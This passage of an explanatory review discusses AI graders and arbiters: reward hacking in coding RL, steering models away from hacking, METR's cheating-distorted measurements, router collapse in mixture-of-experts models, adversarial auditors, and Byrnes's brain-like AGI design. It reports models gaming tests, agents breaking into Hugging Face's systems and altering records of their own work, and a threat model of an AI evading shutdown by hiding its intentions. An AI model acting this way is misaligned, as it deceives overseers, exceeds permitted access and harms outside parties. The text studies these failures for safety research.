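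Under this score, a model can earn more by copying existing code than by writing its own. A correct new kernel that runs half as fast as the standard code earns 0.8. Handing back the standard code, which the task supplies as a reference, would earn about 1.3 if no check caught it. Baronio and colleagues found models copying the reference and tricking the grader in other ways. They studied these failures and wrote strict rules to catch them before scoring. They also tested correctness on random inputs, which makes stored answers much less useful.

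A stronger starting model also helped. A 7-billion-parameter model hacked the reward and failed to learn the task, so the researchers switched to the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B. After training, they tested it on 100 new tasks, with 16 parallel attempts at each task and eight rounds of revision per attempt. It produced a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks, compared with 56% before training. The average speed of its best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of the standard code.

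The invented prime-counting example shows why a stronger model might hack less. If nine of the fifteen honest attempts pass instead of three, the average reward rises to 0.625, and special-casing earns 0.375 above the average instead of 0.75. Training still reinforces special-casing, though less strongly, so the grader needs fixing too.

Baronio and colleagues do not compare training runs with and without their checks, so it is hard to tell how much each remedy contributed. Rules based on observed failures protect mainly against exploits that someone has already noticed. A stronger model may solve more tasks as intended, but it may also find exploits that a weaker one could not.

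### Steering a model away from hacking

Developers can also change the model's behaviour while it works, without changing the grader. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They used programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, so that no honest solution could pass. The model hacked 27% of these tasks and solved 75% of the original versions with correct tests.

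Representation engineering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. Meek and colleagues compared the activations when the model was planning a hack with those when it was declining one, and used the difference to find a direction associated with hacking. One of their methods, called capping, intervenes only when the activations go too far in that direction:

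h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v

Here h is the set of activations, v is the hacking direction, p measures how far h extends along v, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 2, the method reduces p from 5 to 2 but leaves a p of 1 unchanged.

Capping reduced hacking to 3% or less without significantly changing how many of the original tasks the model solved. The best result came from adding a direction that Meek and colleagues had optimized to make honest responses more likely. Adding it lowered hacking to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the original tasks.

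A written set of rules against hacking worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 2%. Prohibitions had only a weak effect in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where they had to counteract hundreds of training steps that rewarded hacks. Meek and colleagues were not training the model, so their rules only had to influence its existing tendencies. They also warn that written rules can lose their effect in long tasks or when another prompt contradicts them.

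The experiment covered only one model and one main set of coding tasks. Training a model to satisfy an activation monitor could bring back the original problem, because the model might learn to hide the activations the monitor measures. Meek and colleagues avoided this by using their directions only after training.

### From hacking to other misconduct

A model that earns rewards by cheating on tests might also become less trustworthy elsewhere. Meek and colleagues raise the concern that uncaught hacking may lead to broader misalignment, citing research that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Hu and colleagues took their exploits and five prompts from the same research. According to Hu and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers saw cases of misaligned reasoning behind answers that looked safe.

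Meek and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence of a link. The directions they found in coding tasks also reduced hacking on 309 questions unrelated to code, after they adjusted the thresholds. They then had the model write short stories in which the main character faces a question that would be costly to answer honestly. Pushing the activations towards hacking made the characters lie more often, and pushing them away from it made the characters lie less often, though the effect was smaller. These results suggest that hacking and lying have something in common internally in this model. They do not show that training on hacks causes lying, and lying in fiction is very different from deceiving a user.

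Whether the training prompt permits hacking could affect how far the behaviour spreads. Rewarding a permitted hack also rewards following instructions, whereas rewarding a forbidden one reinforces breaking a rule and perhaps hiding it. The concealment in Hu and colleagues' results fits this explanation, but they did not test whether models trained under prohibitions behaved worse outside coding. Permitting hacks also has an obvious drawback, because developers give up on making the model solve the training tasks honestly.

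### When cheating breaks a measurement

Evaluators also use graders to measure what a model can do, and cheating can make the result almost meaningless. In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some attempts the model uncovered information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted the expected answer.

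The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

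To see why the gap is so large, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four successful cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if the evaluators discard them. None of these rates is clearly right, because a model that cheated might or might not have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding cheats also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

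METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals. It also thought the wording of prompts and tasks could affect how often a model cheats.

Even if a later model appeared to cheat less, the problem might remain. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect more serious problems. If a future model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

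### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. The hardwired arbiter was an automated grader that rewarded agents for retrieving a secret string from a target program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged messages and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They could already work out the secret strings, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the grader, not stealing answers. This conclusion is tentative because METR's investigators relied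 heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead names the search for solutions online as a primary cause. OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring of the models' reasoning. It is also using graders more widely that assess how an agent did a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is broken.

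### A habit or a reaction to bad tests

Training might give models a general habit of seeking the score, or the models might only be reacting to flaws in particular tests. Repairing the tests would correct the behavior in the second case, but a model with the general habit would look for ways around a new grader even if it could do the task honestly.

OpenAI's training records support the idea that models learn a habit of seeking the score. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that cheating increased during training runs that contributed to the model most responsible for the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to get the original, copied it and received a reward. During the later hacking test, agents also tried to alter records of their own work. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying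 to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders, which is consistent with such a habit. Meek and colleagues' directions also transfer beyond coding, which suggests that hacking is more than a collection of separate tricks.

There is also strong evidence that the hacking is a reaction to flawed tests. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Meek and colleagues also measured hacking only where an honest solution could not pass, so their 27% does not show how often the model would cheat on a sound test. And when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public products, the tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level in preliminary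 tests, so it must depend heavily on the situation.

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained while agents were already exploiting the shared software they later used in the attack. It may have learned to look for weaknesses in general or learned about the weaknesses of that system. The rise in cheating during training fits either explanation.

Most plausibly, training made these models more inclined to look for a way around a grader, and impossible tasks triggered the behaviour. This would explain why cheating increased over training and was concentrated on tasks that no model had solved. If so, repairing broken tests would remove many opportunities to cheat, but the models would still be inclined to exploit the next flaw.

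A more direct test would be an ablation experiment, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. The Decoder reports that METR recommends such experiments. OpenAI could retrain a model without the tasks on which cheating had earned rewards, then give it both solvable and impossible tasks on an unfamiliar system. If the retrained model cheated much less there than the original, the original had learned a general habit of cheating from those rewards. If it cheated just as often, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the impossible tasks or what the model knew before this training.

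## Learned arbiters and how they fail

Since models keep finding gaps in fixed graders, an obvious response is to let the arbiter learn too. Eurisko could edit its own control loop, and its edits only produced bugs, but neural networks learn far better than Eurisko did. Many large language models now contain a learned arbiter that chooses between subnetworks for every token. A typical failure begins when the arbiter makes an accidental early choice, which changes what the components learn until the choice looks right.

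### How a router starves its experts

A mixture-of-experts network contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the network have many more parameters without doing more computation per token. Training adjusts the router and the experts together so that the whole network predicts text better.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. The router gives every expert a score, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 (an operation called softmax), and picks the expert with the highest probability. The network then multiplies that expert's output by its probability. This makes the router trainable, because when an expert's output helps, a higher probability would have helped more.

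Collapse can start by chance. According to *Robust Experts* (2025), random starting weights and random batches of data give the experts different scores before training has changed anything. Experts with high scores get tokens and improve, while some of the others get no training signal. The router then gives the improved experts even higher scores.

Suppose a router divides tokens among four equally good experts in proportion to e^score. Expert A starts with a score of 0.1 and the others with 0. Each round of training raises an expert's score by four times its share of the tokens.

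| Round | A's lead in score | A's share of tokens | Share of each other expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 27% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 29% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 34% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 44% | 19% |
| 4 | 1.90 | 69% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.25 | 96% | 1% |

A's lead roughly doubles every round. A never misreports anything, unlike the warehouse robot's open-aisle policy, and by round 5 it really is the best expert. The harm is that the other three experts don't learn what they could have.

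*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces the process to two experts and one equation, in which softmax routing and positive feedback are enough to cause an abrupt shift to uneven load. The model also has hysteresis, so weakening the feedback to a level that would have prevented the shift may not reverse it.

Idle experts also recover slowly. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows that when an expert's probability is close to zero, even a strong training signal in its favour barely raises it. With two experts and a steady advantage for the idle one, the recovery time is inversely proportional to the starting probability, so an expert at 0.1% needs about ten times as long as one at 1%. In the paper's simplified model with trainable experts, the router eventually settles on a mixture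 in which every expert keeps some probability, but its probabilities can stay highly concentrated for a long time first.

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) measured the damage from collapse in a language model with 256 experts, four of which processed each token. Without balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, so it processed about 28% of all tokens instead of 1.6%. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it was choosing between, was 39.8 without balancing and about 35.6 with it. A balanced model with 32 experts reached 39.7, so collapse cancelled almost all the benefit of having eight times as many experts.

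### The fixed repair

The usual repair is a penalty that designers add to the training objective. Fedus and colleagues use

penalty = α × N × Σ f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives, P_i is the router's average probability for that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Leaving out α, four evenly used experts give

4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1

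If the router sends every token to one expert with full confidence, the result is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

Because f_i counts whole tokens, training cannot adjust it directly, so the penalty works through P_i. The pressure to lower an expert's probability is proportional to the expert's share of tokens. If one expert receives 70% of the tokens and the other three receive 10% each, the pressure on the busy expert is seven times as strong as on each of the others.

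The learned arbiter is thus under the control of a hardwired one, since the router cannot change the formula or α. The penalty is still a proxy, and in principle a router could exploit it. Fedus and colleagues say that even routing minimizes the penalty, but there are exceptions. Suppose that a router with two experts sends six of every ten tokens to A with a probability of 0.51, and the other four to B with a probability of 1. The average probabilities are then 0.306 for A and 0.694 for B, and the penalty is

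2 × (0.6 × 0.306 + 0.4 × 0.694) = 0.92

This is below the 1 that a perfectly even router gets. The loophole seems to matter little in practice, because routers trained with the penalty tend to end up with nearly even loads.

### What forced balance costs

Designers want even loads both to prevent collapse and to avoid delays, since experts often run on separate chips and the whole system waits for the busiest one. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these aims can conflict. The model may need uneven specialization, and if α is too large, a penalty that helps the hardware interferes with learning to predict text.

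Hardware limits can also directly reduce the computation a model does. In the Switch Transformer, each expert has a fixed capacity, and tokens sent to a full expert skip the layer. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and 25% spare capacity, each expert can take 312 tokens. If the router sends 400 to one expert, 88 of them skip the layer. In Fedus and colleagues' experiments, this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

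The penalty itself can do little harm to the model's performance. Shazeer and colleagues used a different pair of penalties. When they made both 100 times stronger, perplexity stayed at 35.7 while the load on the busiest expert fell from 1.37 to 1.07 times the average. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and found that 0.01 balanced the load quickly without interfering with training.

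Balanced loads don't show that the router has learned anything useful. In experiments with two versions of the Switch Transformer, *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) found an imbalance of less than 0.4% with the penalty and only around 10% without it. The router's average confidence was about 0.55 to 0.60 in either case, which the paper interprets as essentially random routing. The penalty evened out the load but didn't improve the choice of expert. The result also shows that leaving out the penalty doesn't always cause severe collapse.

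The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a method, explained in *MoE-CE* (2025), that mostly avoids the penalty. Each expert has a bias that starts at zero. After every training step, a fixed rule counts how often the router selected each expert, then slightly lowers the bias of overused experts and raises the bias of underused ones. The router adds each expert's bias to its score and selects the experts with the highest totals. Suppose a token scores 0.62 for expert A and 0.60 for expert B, but overuse has lowered A's bias to −0.03. A's total is then 0.59, so the token goes to B.

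The rule uses a count of actual selections, so if an expert's score keeps rising, its bias just falls further. The warehouse robot's arbiter had no such count to check the confidence reports against. The rule also operates outside the training objective, so it adds no gradient that competes with predicting text.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports better performance and better balance than with the usual penalty, in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the method in a much larger model, along with a small added penalty against extreme imbalance within a single sequence. The load stayed balanced enough that DeepSeek-V3 dropped no tokens during training. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) instead reports that DeepSeek found the bias alone worse than the penalty, and a combination best.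 DeepSeek's own papers deserve more weight on what DeepSeek found, though DeepSeek developed the method.

### Sub-policies that never yield

Routers divide control among components at a single moment, while hierarchical reinforcement learning divides it over time. A high-level policy picks a sub-policy, or option, such as "walk to the door", which controls behaviour until its termination rule returns control to the high-level policy. The option-critic method (2017) learns the options and their termination rules from reward. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues write in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) that such methods tend to fail in practice and often converge to degenerate options.

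Options can degenerate in two opposite ways. One option may keep control for the whole task, so it must learn all of it while the others go unused. Or every option may stop after a single step, which leaves the high-level policy choosing each movement as if there were no options.

Reward alone does little to prevent either outcome. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a building. It earns the same 10 whether four options each cover one corridor, one option covers the whole route, or the high-level policy picks a new option at every step. Dividing the route into corridors might help the robot learn the next building faster, but the reward for crossing this one doesn't include that benefit.

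### A metacontroller over a frozen model

Kobayashi and colleagues at Google found a way to learn useful divisions. They first trained a base model to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved around a simple grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The data contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

The researchers then froze the base model and added a metacontroller, a second network that steers the base model by changing its internal activations. At each step, the metacontroller combines its current instruction with a proposed new one:

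instruction = β × new + (1 − β) × old

A β close to 0 keeps the old instruction, and a β close to 1 replaces it with the new one. During this stage the metacontroller had access to the whole sequence, including the future, but a penalty limited how much information its instructions carried. β settled close to 0 or 1, although nothing in the training forced it to, and it jumped when the agent's subgoal changed.

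For the final stage, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the part that looked into the future with a policy that saw only the past. They trained this policy by reinforcement learning to choose instructions, rewarding it only for completing an entire sequence of subgoals. Sampling single actions from the base model would succeed about once in a million tries, so ordinary reinforcement learning would almost never get a reward to learn from. Choosing among longer-lasting instructions makes success much more likely. For example, if a task has four ordered subgoals and there are eight possible instructions, choosing at random succeeds once in 4,096 tries. The new policy reached a high success rate, while all the comparison methods failed to learn within a million episodes.

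Two of those comparisons resemble the two ways options degenerate. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the base model and the metacontroller together, most penalty settings produced only one switch, at the very start of the sequence. Later reinforcement learning almost never succeeded, but this problem could not be detected from the training score alone because the joint training had still minimized its own objective. In the other comparison, they forced a switch at every step, and the success rate started fairly high but did not improve.

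The successful version depended on freezing the base model while the switching rule formed, so that the model could not adapt to the metacontroller. It also depended on freezing the switching rule during reinforcement learning, so that reward could not push the rule towards never yielding. The tasks were also built from a small set of clear subgoals, and Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the method still needs testing on larger models and more realistic tasks.

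### An auditor trained against a hacker

A learned judge has a harder task than a router, because training may reward the model being judged for fooling the judge. To prepare for this, Beigi and colleagues train two models against each other in the first stage of their method. A language model called the hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model without being detected, while a small network called the auditor learns to distinguish the hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred.

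The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, which contain information that is missing from the final score. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 high-scoring genuine answers with 500 high-scoring exploits. The reward model's average scores for the two groups were almost identical, at 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor, which estimates how likely an answer is to be genuine, averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits.

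Training a hacker and an auditor together can easily fail. If the auditor improves too quickly, the hacker gets no useful signal about how to evade it, and if the auditor improves too slowly, it misses new exploits. After a warm-up period, Beigi and colleagues therefore updated the auditor only when the hacker was evading it. They also stored exploits that the auditor had missed, so that it would not forget old exploits while learning new ones.

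In the second stage they froze the auditor and used it to train an ordinary policy. The policy's reward was

reward model's score × A^γ

where A is the auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine and γ sets how severe the correction is. With γ = 2 and the averages above, a genuine answer earns 0.91 × 0.89² = 0.72, while an exploit earns 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B include a useful comparison, in which Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the hacker's answers instead of using the auditor:

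| | Before reinforcement learning | No protection | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding tasks solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining also used the hacker's answers, so the auditor's advantage does not come only from exposure to more exploits. The auditor also reduced helpfulness much less than the KL penalty did. But the policy still cheated on coding tests nearly five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

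The auditor was also less effective against kinds of cheating it had not been trained on. An auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced cheating on code from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

Beigi and colleagues argue that the frozen auditor is robust because it has already faced a hacker trying to evade it. That is plausible for training runs like theirs. But for the policy, the frozen auditor is another hardwired arbiter, and it misclassified 4% to 9% of answers, depending on the task. A stronger policy or a longer search might find the exploits it misses.

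### Should a judge share the actor's weights?

A judge can be a separate model or share most of its weights with the model it judges. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, argue that sharing weights makes cheating harder. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate planning problems from English into a formal language that a fixed program called a solver can read. The solver only checks whether it can find a plan for the formal version, so if the English problem is to stack three blocks and the model writes a goal that mentions only two, the solver can find a plan for the wrong task.

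One network plays three roles. The actor writes the translation, the judge predicts whether the solver will succeed, and the editor repairs translations that fail. The roles share about 95% of the weights. The actor's reward combines the solver's result with the judge's score.

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about how much a small change in the weights can raise the actor's reward without a matching gain in correctness. If the actor, judge and editor are separate models, the largest expected gain grows with √P, where P is the number of weights in the actor. If they share weights, it grows at most with √h, where h is the number of weights that only the actor uses. In their model, h is about 1.7% of the total. Since √0.017 is about 0.13, sharing would reduce the possible gain from cheating to roughly an eighth. The reasoning is that most changes that help the actor cheat would also disrupt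 the judge or the editor, so training would tend to undo them.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions: it covers only a single small step, treats the direction that helps the actor cheat as random, and assumes that training the judge and the editor constrains every direction in the shared weights. If k directions remain free, the limit becomes √(h + k). Zhang and colleagues used about 12,000 solver interactions, which could supply perhaps tens of thousands of distinct training signals for about 6.6 billion shared weights. If those signals leave most directions free, sharing weights offers almost no protection.

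The theorem considers only changes that do not affect the judge or the editor, so it also leaves out the most worrying possibility, a change that makes the actor cheat and the judge approve of the cheating. Shared weights could make such a change easier. Solver results would correct the judge in some cases, but not when the solver itself accepts a weakened goal.

Three separate models solved none of the problems in a difficult block-stacking test, while the shared model solved 71%. This shows that the separate models failed to learn the task, but it doesn't measure how often such models cheat.

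There is better evidence that having a judge helps. Among translations that the solver could solve, 6.4% misrepresented the original problem, compared with 33.3% when Zhang and colleagues removed the judge. The judge's training target doesn't explain this benefit. The judge learns to predict the solver's result, so a perfect judge would give every solvable translation a score of 1, whether or not the translation was faithful. The actual judge gave faithful ones an average of 0.76 and unfaithful ones 0.48. The judge seems to have been useful partly because it had not fully learned its target. If so, further training could make it less useful.

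### Capture and harmless specialization

Uneven control can be harmless. Shazeer and colleagues found that experts tend to specialize by syntax and meaning, which is much of the reason for having them. Suppose a model with two experts receives equal amounts of English and French text, and the router sends nearly all the English to one expert and nearly all the French to the other. The total load is even, although the router concentrates almost completely on one expert for each token. Xu and colleagues note that balanced totals can hide this kind of concentration. The concentration does no harm if each expert is better at its own language.

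The same load figures could also result from a division that arose by chance and kept an expert from learning something it would have done better. To distinguish the two, researchers need to measure performance under a different division. Sending some French tokens to the English expert would show whether the router's present choice is right, but finding out what that expert could have learned from more French text requires a second training run. The comparison by Shazeer and colleagues is convincing because they trained otherwise identical models with and without balancing, and the balanced ones predicted text better.

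Router collapse shows that learned control can fail even when no component gains by exploiting it. The router and the experts are all trained to reduce the same prediction error, and an expert gets no extra reward for being chosen. In a fixed auction, by contrast, a bidder can learn to increase its own profit in ways that harm the system. Mixture-of-experts models therefore provide little evidence about how a learned arbiter would handle components whose objectives differ from the system's.

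The auditor did face such an opponent, but only during the first stage, when Beigi and colleagues controlled the pace of the contest. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an auditor could keep learning from the policy it supervises without that policy gradually changing what the auditor treats as normal.

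## The proposal to steer a brain-like AGI with hardwired circuits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes thinks engineers may one day build it by imitating how the brain learns. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026) summarizes his latest revision of a long series on how to keep such a system safe. In his view, a small set of innate circuits gives a large learning system all its goals. These circuits are a hardwired arbiter, but they depend on learned parts for information about what the rest of the brain is thinking.

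### Two subsystems

The Learning Subsystem, as Byrnes calls it, makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus. Genes specify its layout and learning rules, but he thinks it starts without content, so its first outputs are useless. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs reflexes and supplies the reward that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

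The Steering Subsystem has its own sensory processing. A mouse's brainstem can detect an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a bird, and make the mouse run. The mouse's visual cortex may also learn to represent birds, but genes cannot connect the neurons that represent them to the running circuit, because which neurons those are depends on what the mouse learns.

Innate circuits can still change. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, note that the strengths of an animal's drives shift at puberty, or when it gains fat or social rank. They compare this to a program updating a variable rather than a neural network adjusting its weights. Circuits count as hardwired here as long as the learning they govern does not rewrite them.

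Neuroscientists disagree most about whether the cortex starts without content. Byrnes thinks it does, and he counts Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins among those who would broadly agree. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would disagree, because they think evolution built specialized modules into the cortex. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained.

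Chen and Macosko offer new evidence for the division. In recent atlases of the mouse brain, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex and cerebellum mostly repeat a few types many times. This is the expected pattern if innate drives need custom-built circuits and learning needs many copies of a general one. But similar cells could still have inborn patterns of connection, so a count of cell types cannot show that the cortex starts empty. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea, so they did not arrive at the division independently.

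### One thought about cake

Byrnes explains the loop with the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. The genome contains no concept of it. At the first bite, innate taste circuits respond to the sugar, and the brain assigns credit to whatever thought is active at that moment, so the thought of eating prinsesstårta becomes linked to a sweet taste and a good outcome.

Suppose the same person later sits down hungry in a café.

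1. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought: "I'll order the cake."
2. Thought Assessors, which are learned predictors, each predict one innate signal, such as a sweet taste or nausea. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and so on. The result is a verdict on the whole thought, which Byrnes calls its valence.
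4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can control movement. If it is low, the brain drops the thought and tries another.
5. The innate signals that follow, such as the actual taste, correct the assessors.

Byrnes says the fixed rule for combining the predictions in an AGI could be as simple as a weighted average. In an invented example, three assessors predict pleasant taste, stomach discomfort and friendly company on a scale from 0 to 1. They predict 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 for the cake, and 0.3, 0 and 0.4 for a cup of tea. Hunger sets the weights at 4, −2 and 2, while nausea sets them at 1, −6 and 2.

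| Thought | Valence when hungry | Valence when nauseous |
|---|---|---|
| Order the cake | 3.6 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 3.8 | 0.9 − 1.8 + 0.8 = −0.1 |
| Order tea | 1.2 − 0 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 0.3 − 0 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

The person switches from cake to tea without learning anything new, because only the fixed circuits' weights have changed. Byrnes thinks this could be a safety feature, since designers could redirect an AGI's goals immediately by changing such weights, but he admits he has no good plan for using it.

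One more assessor, not included in the sums, estimates a thought's overall valence directly. The Steering Subsystem can use that estimate or override it. Byrnes uses this to explain why a salt-deprived rat was suddenly drawn to a cue for a taste it had disliked. In his account, the learned estimate was still negative, but a different assessor predicted salt, and the innate circuits, which respond to a salt shortage, overrode the estimate.

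*Social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the cake example doesn't show planning, because Byrnes has learned from other people to associate hunger or thoughts of food with ordering it. If so, the loop could still govern the behaviour, but we would learn less from the example about how people plan for situations nobody has shown them how to handle.

### Where learning could mislead the fixed circuits

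The first way a learned component can exploit the hardwired circuits is through the choice of thought. Learning strengthens thoughts that get a high valence, and a thought about buying cake can get one by including the taste and omitting the bill. Byrnes links this to motivated reasoning. He also describes making himself cry by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain. He cannot cry at will, but he has learned which thought makes an assessor predict crying. This is hijacking, because the innate crying circuit responds normally to a situation that does not exist.

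Credit can also go to the wrong thought. If a stranger punches someone who is remembering a television show, that person's brain could learn to associate the show with pain. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly prevents this by shifting attention to the pain before it assigns credit. Evolution seems to have added restrictions too, since rats readily link nausea with tastes and shocks with sounds, but not nausea with sounds or shocks with tastes. Even so, the first concept that predicts a signal well tends to keep the credit, as in the blocking experiments with rats.

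Some of the assessors' errors can take longer to discover. While the Steering Subsystem uses the learned guess of overall valence, it has no innate signal to correct that guess. If the assessor rates a career plan at 5 but the plan will lead to loneliness and boredom, an innate signal may not correct the rating until years later, and the thought keeps guiding behavior in the meantime.

The Steering Subsystem's own senses can be fooled too, as when a toy spider on a string frightens someone. Learning can also lead someone to tamper with the subsystem. A person who takes a drug like Ozempic to lose weight is following a learned plan that changes the signals in their hunger circuits. Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the Steering Subsystem carry the receptor these drugs act on. An AGI might tamper more easily, by editing the numbers in its own assessors.

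### Why hardwire anything?

A learner that starts empty has no goals of its own. Byrnes points out that MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and Atari games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. He thinks an AGI would need some innate curiosity to get started, and perhaps an innate tendency to attend to people and speech, as newborns seem to have. Later it could seek information because it had learned from experience that information is useful, but it would have no such experience at the start.

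The second argument is that innate drives last. Parents can shape a child's behaviour while the child lives at home, but adults who have lived for years in a distant city often settle into habits that suit them better. Byrnes expects the same of an AGI that keeps learning after its release. Its designers control its "childhood" but not the world it enters afterwards, so he thinks its eventual character will depend mostly on that world and on its reward function. People keep getting hungry and wanting company however much they learn, which supports his view. It is less clear that a drive's effects last as reliably as the drive itself, since two people with a similar need for approval can seek it in different ways.

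Byrnes also argues that kindness and a sense of justice have innate roots, just as hunger does. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and other social behaviour. Chen and Macosko cite case studies in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases make it harder to argue that such motives come from reasoning alone. They don't show that a drive is located where the electrode was, because they involve individual patients and stimulation can affect connected regions.

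The design would also help designers interpret part of the system. In the café example, they could see that taste contributed 3.6 to the cake's valence without understanding how the cortex represents cake. An AGI might have assessors for curiosity, altruism and obedience to norms, and its designers could check which of them made a plan attractive. But this readout would be only as accurate as the assessors' predictions.

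### A reward function nobody can write yet

Byrnes argues for innate circuits, but he says that nobody knows the right code for the reward function, and that the wrong code would make an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare. For example, a programmer might reward an AGI for increasing the balance of a bank account. Byrnes expects this to work until the AGI becomes capable enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website.

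Programmers usually deal with such failures by trial and error. They train the system, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well today but will eventually fail, because an AI that is good at planning will foresee that it might be switched off and work around that, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions until its programmers can no longer stop it.

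That prediction depends on the AI having what Byrnes calls consequentialist preferences, meaning preferences about the future state of the world. Staying in operation helps satisfy almost any such preference. Other preferences concern what one is doing now, such as not wanting to lie. Humans have both kinds, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could too, but he doesn't claim to know how to get the right mixture. An AGI with no preferences about the future would be safer, he says, but it would achieve so little that less careful competitors would overtake it.

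Byrnes also warns readers not to be reassured by today's language models, which mostly follow instructions sensibly. He thinks they do so because they learn mainly by imitating human text, a benefit he does not expect a brain-like AGI to share. He therefore wants researchers to treat reward function design as a field in its own right. The field would add to the few existing ideas, such as rewarding curiosity or inferring a reward from people's behaviour, and he hopes it would connect with research on how human social instincts work.

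### A small judge and a capable learner

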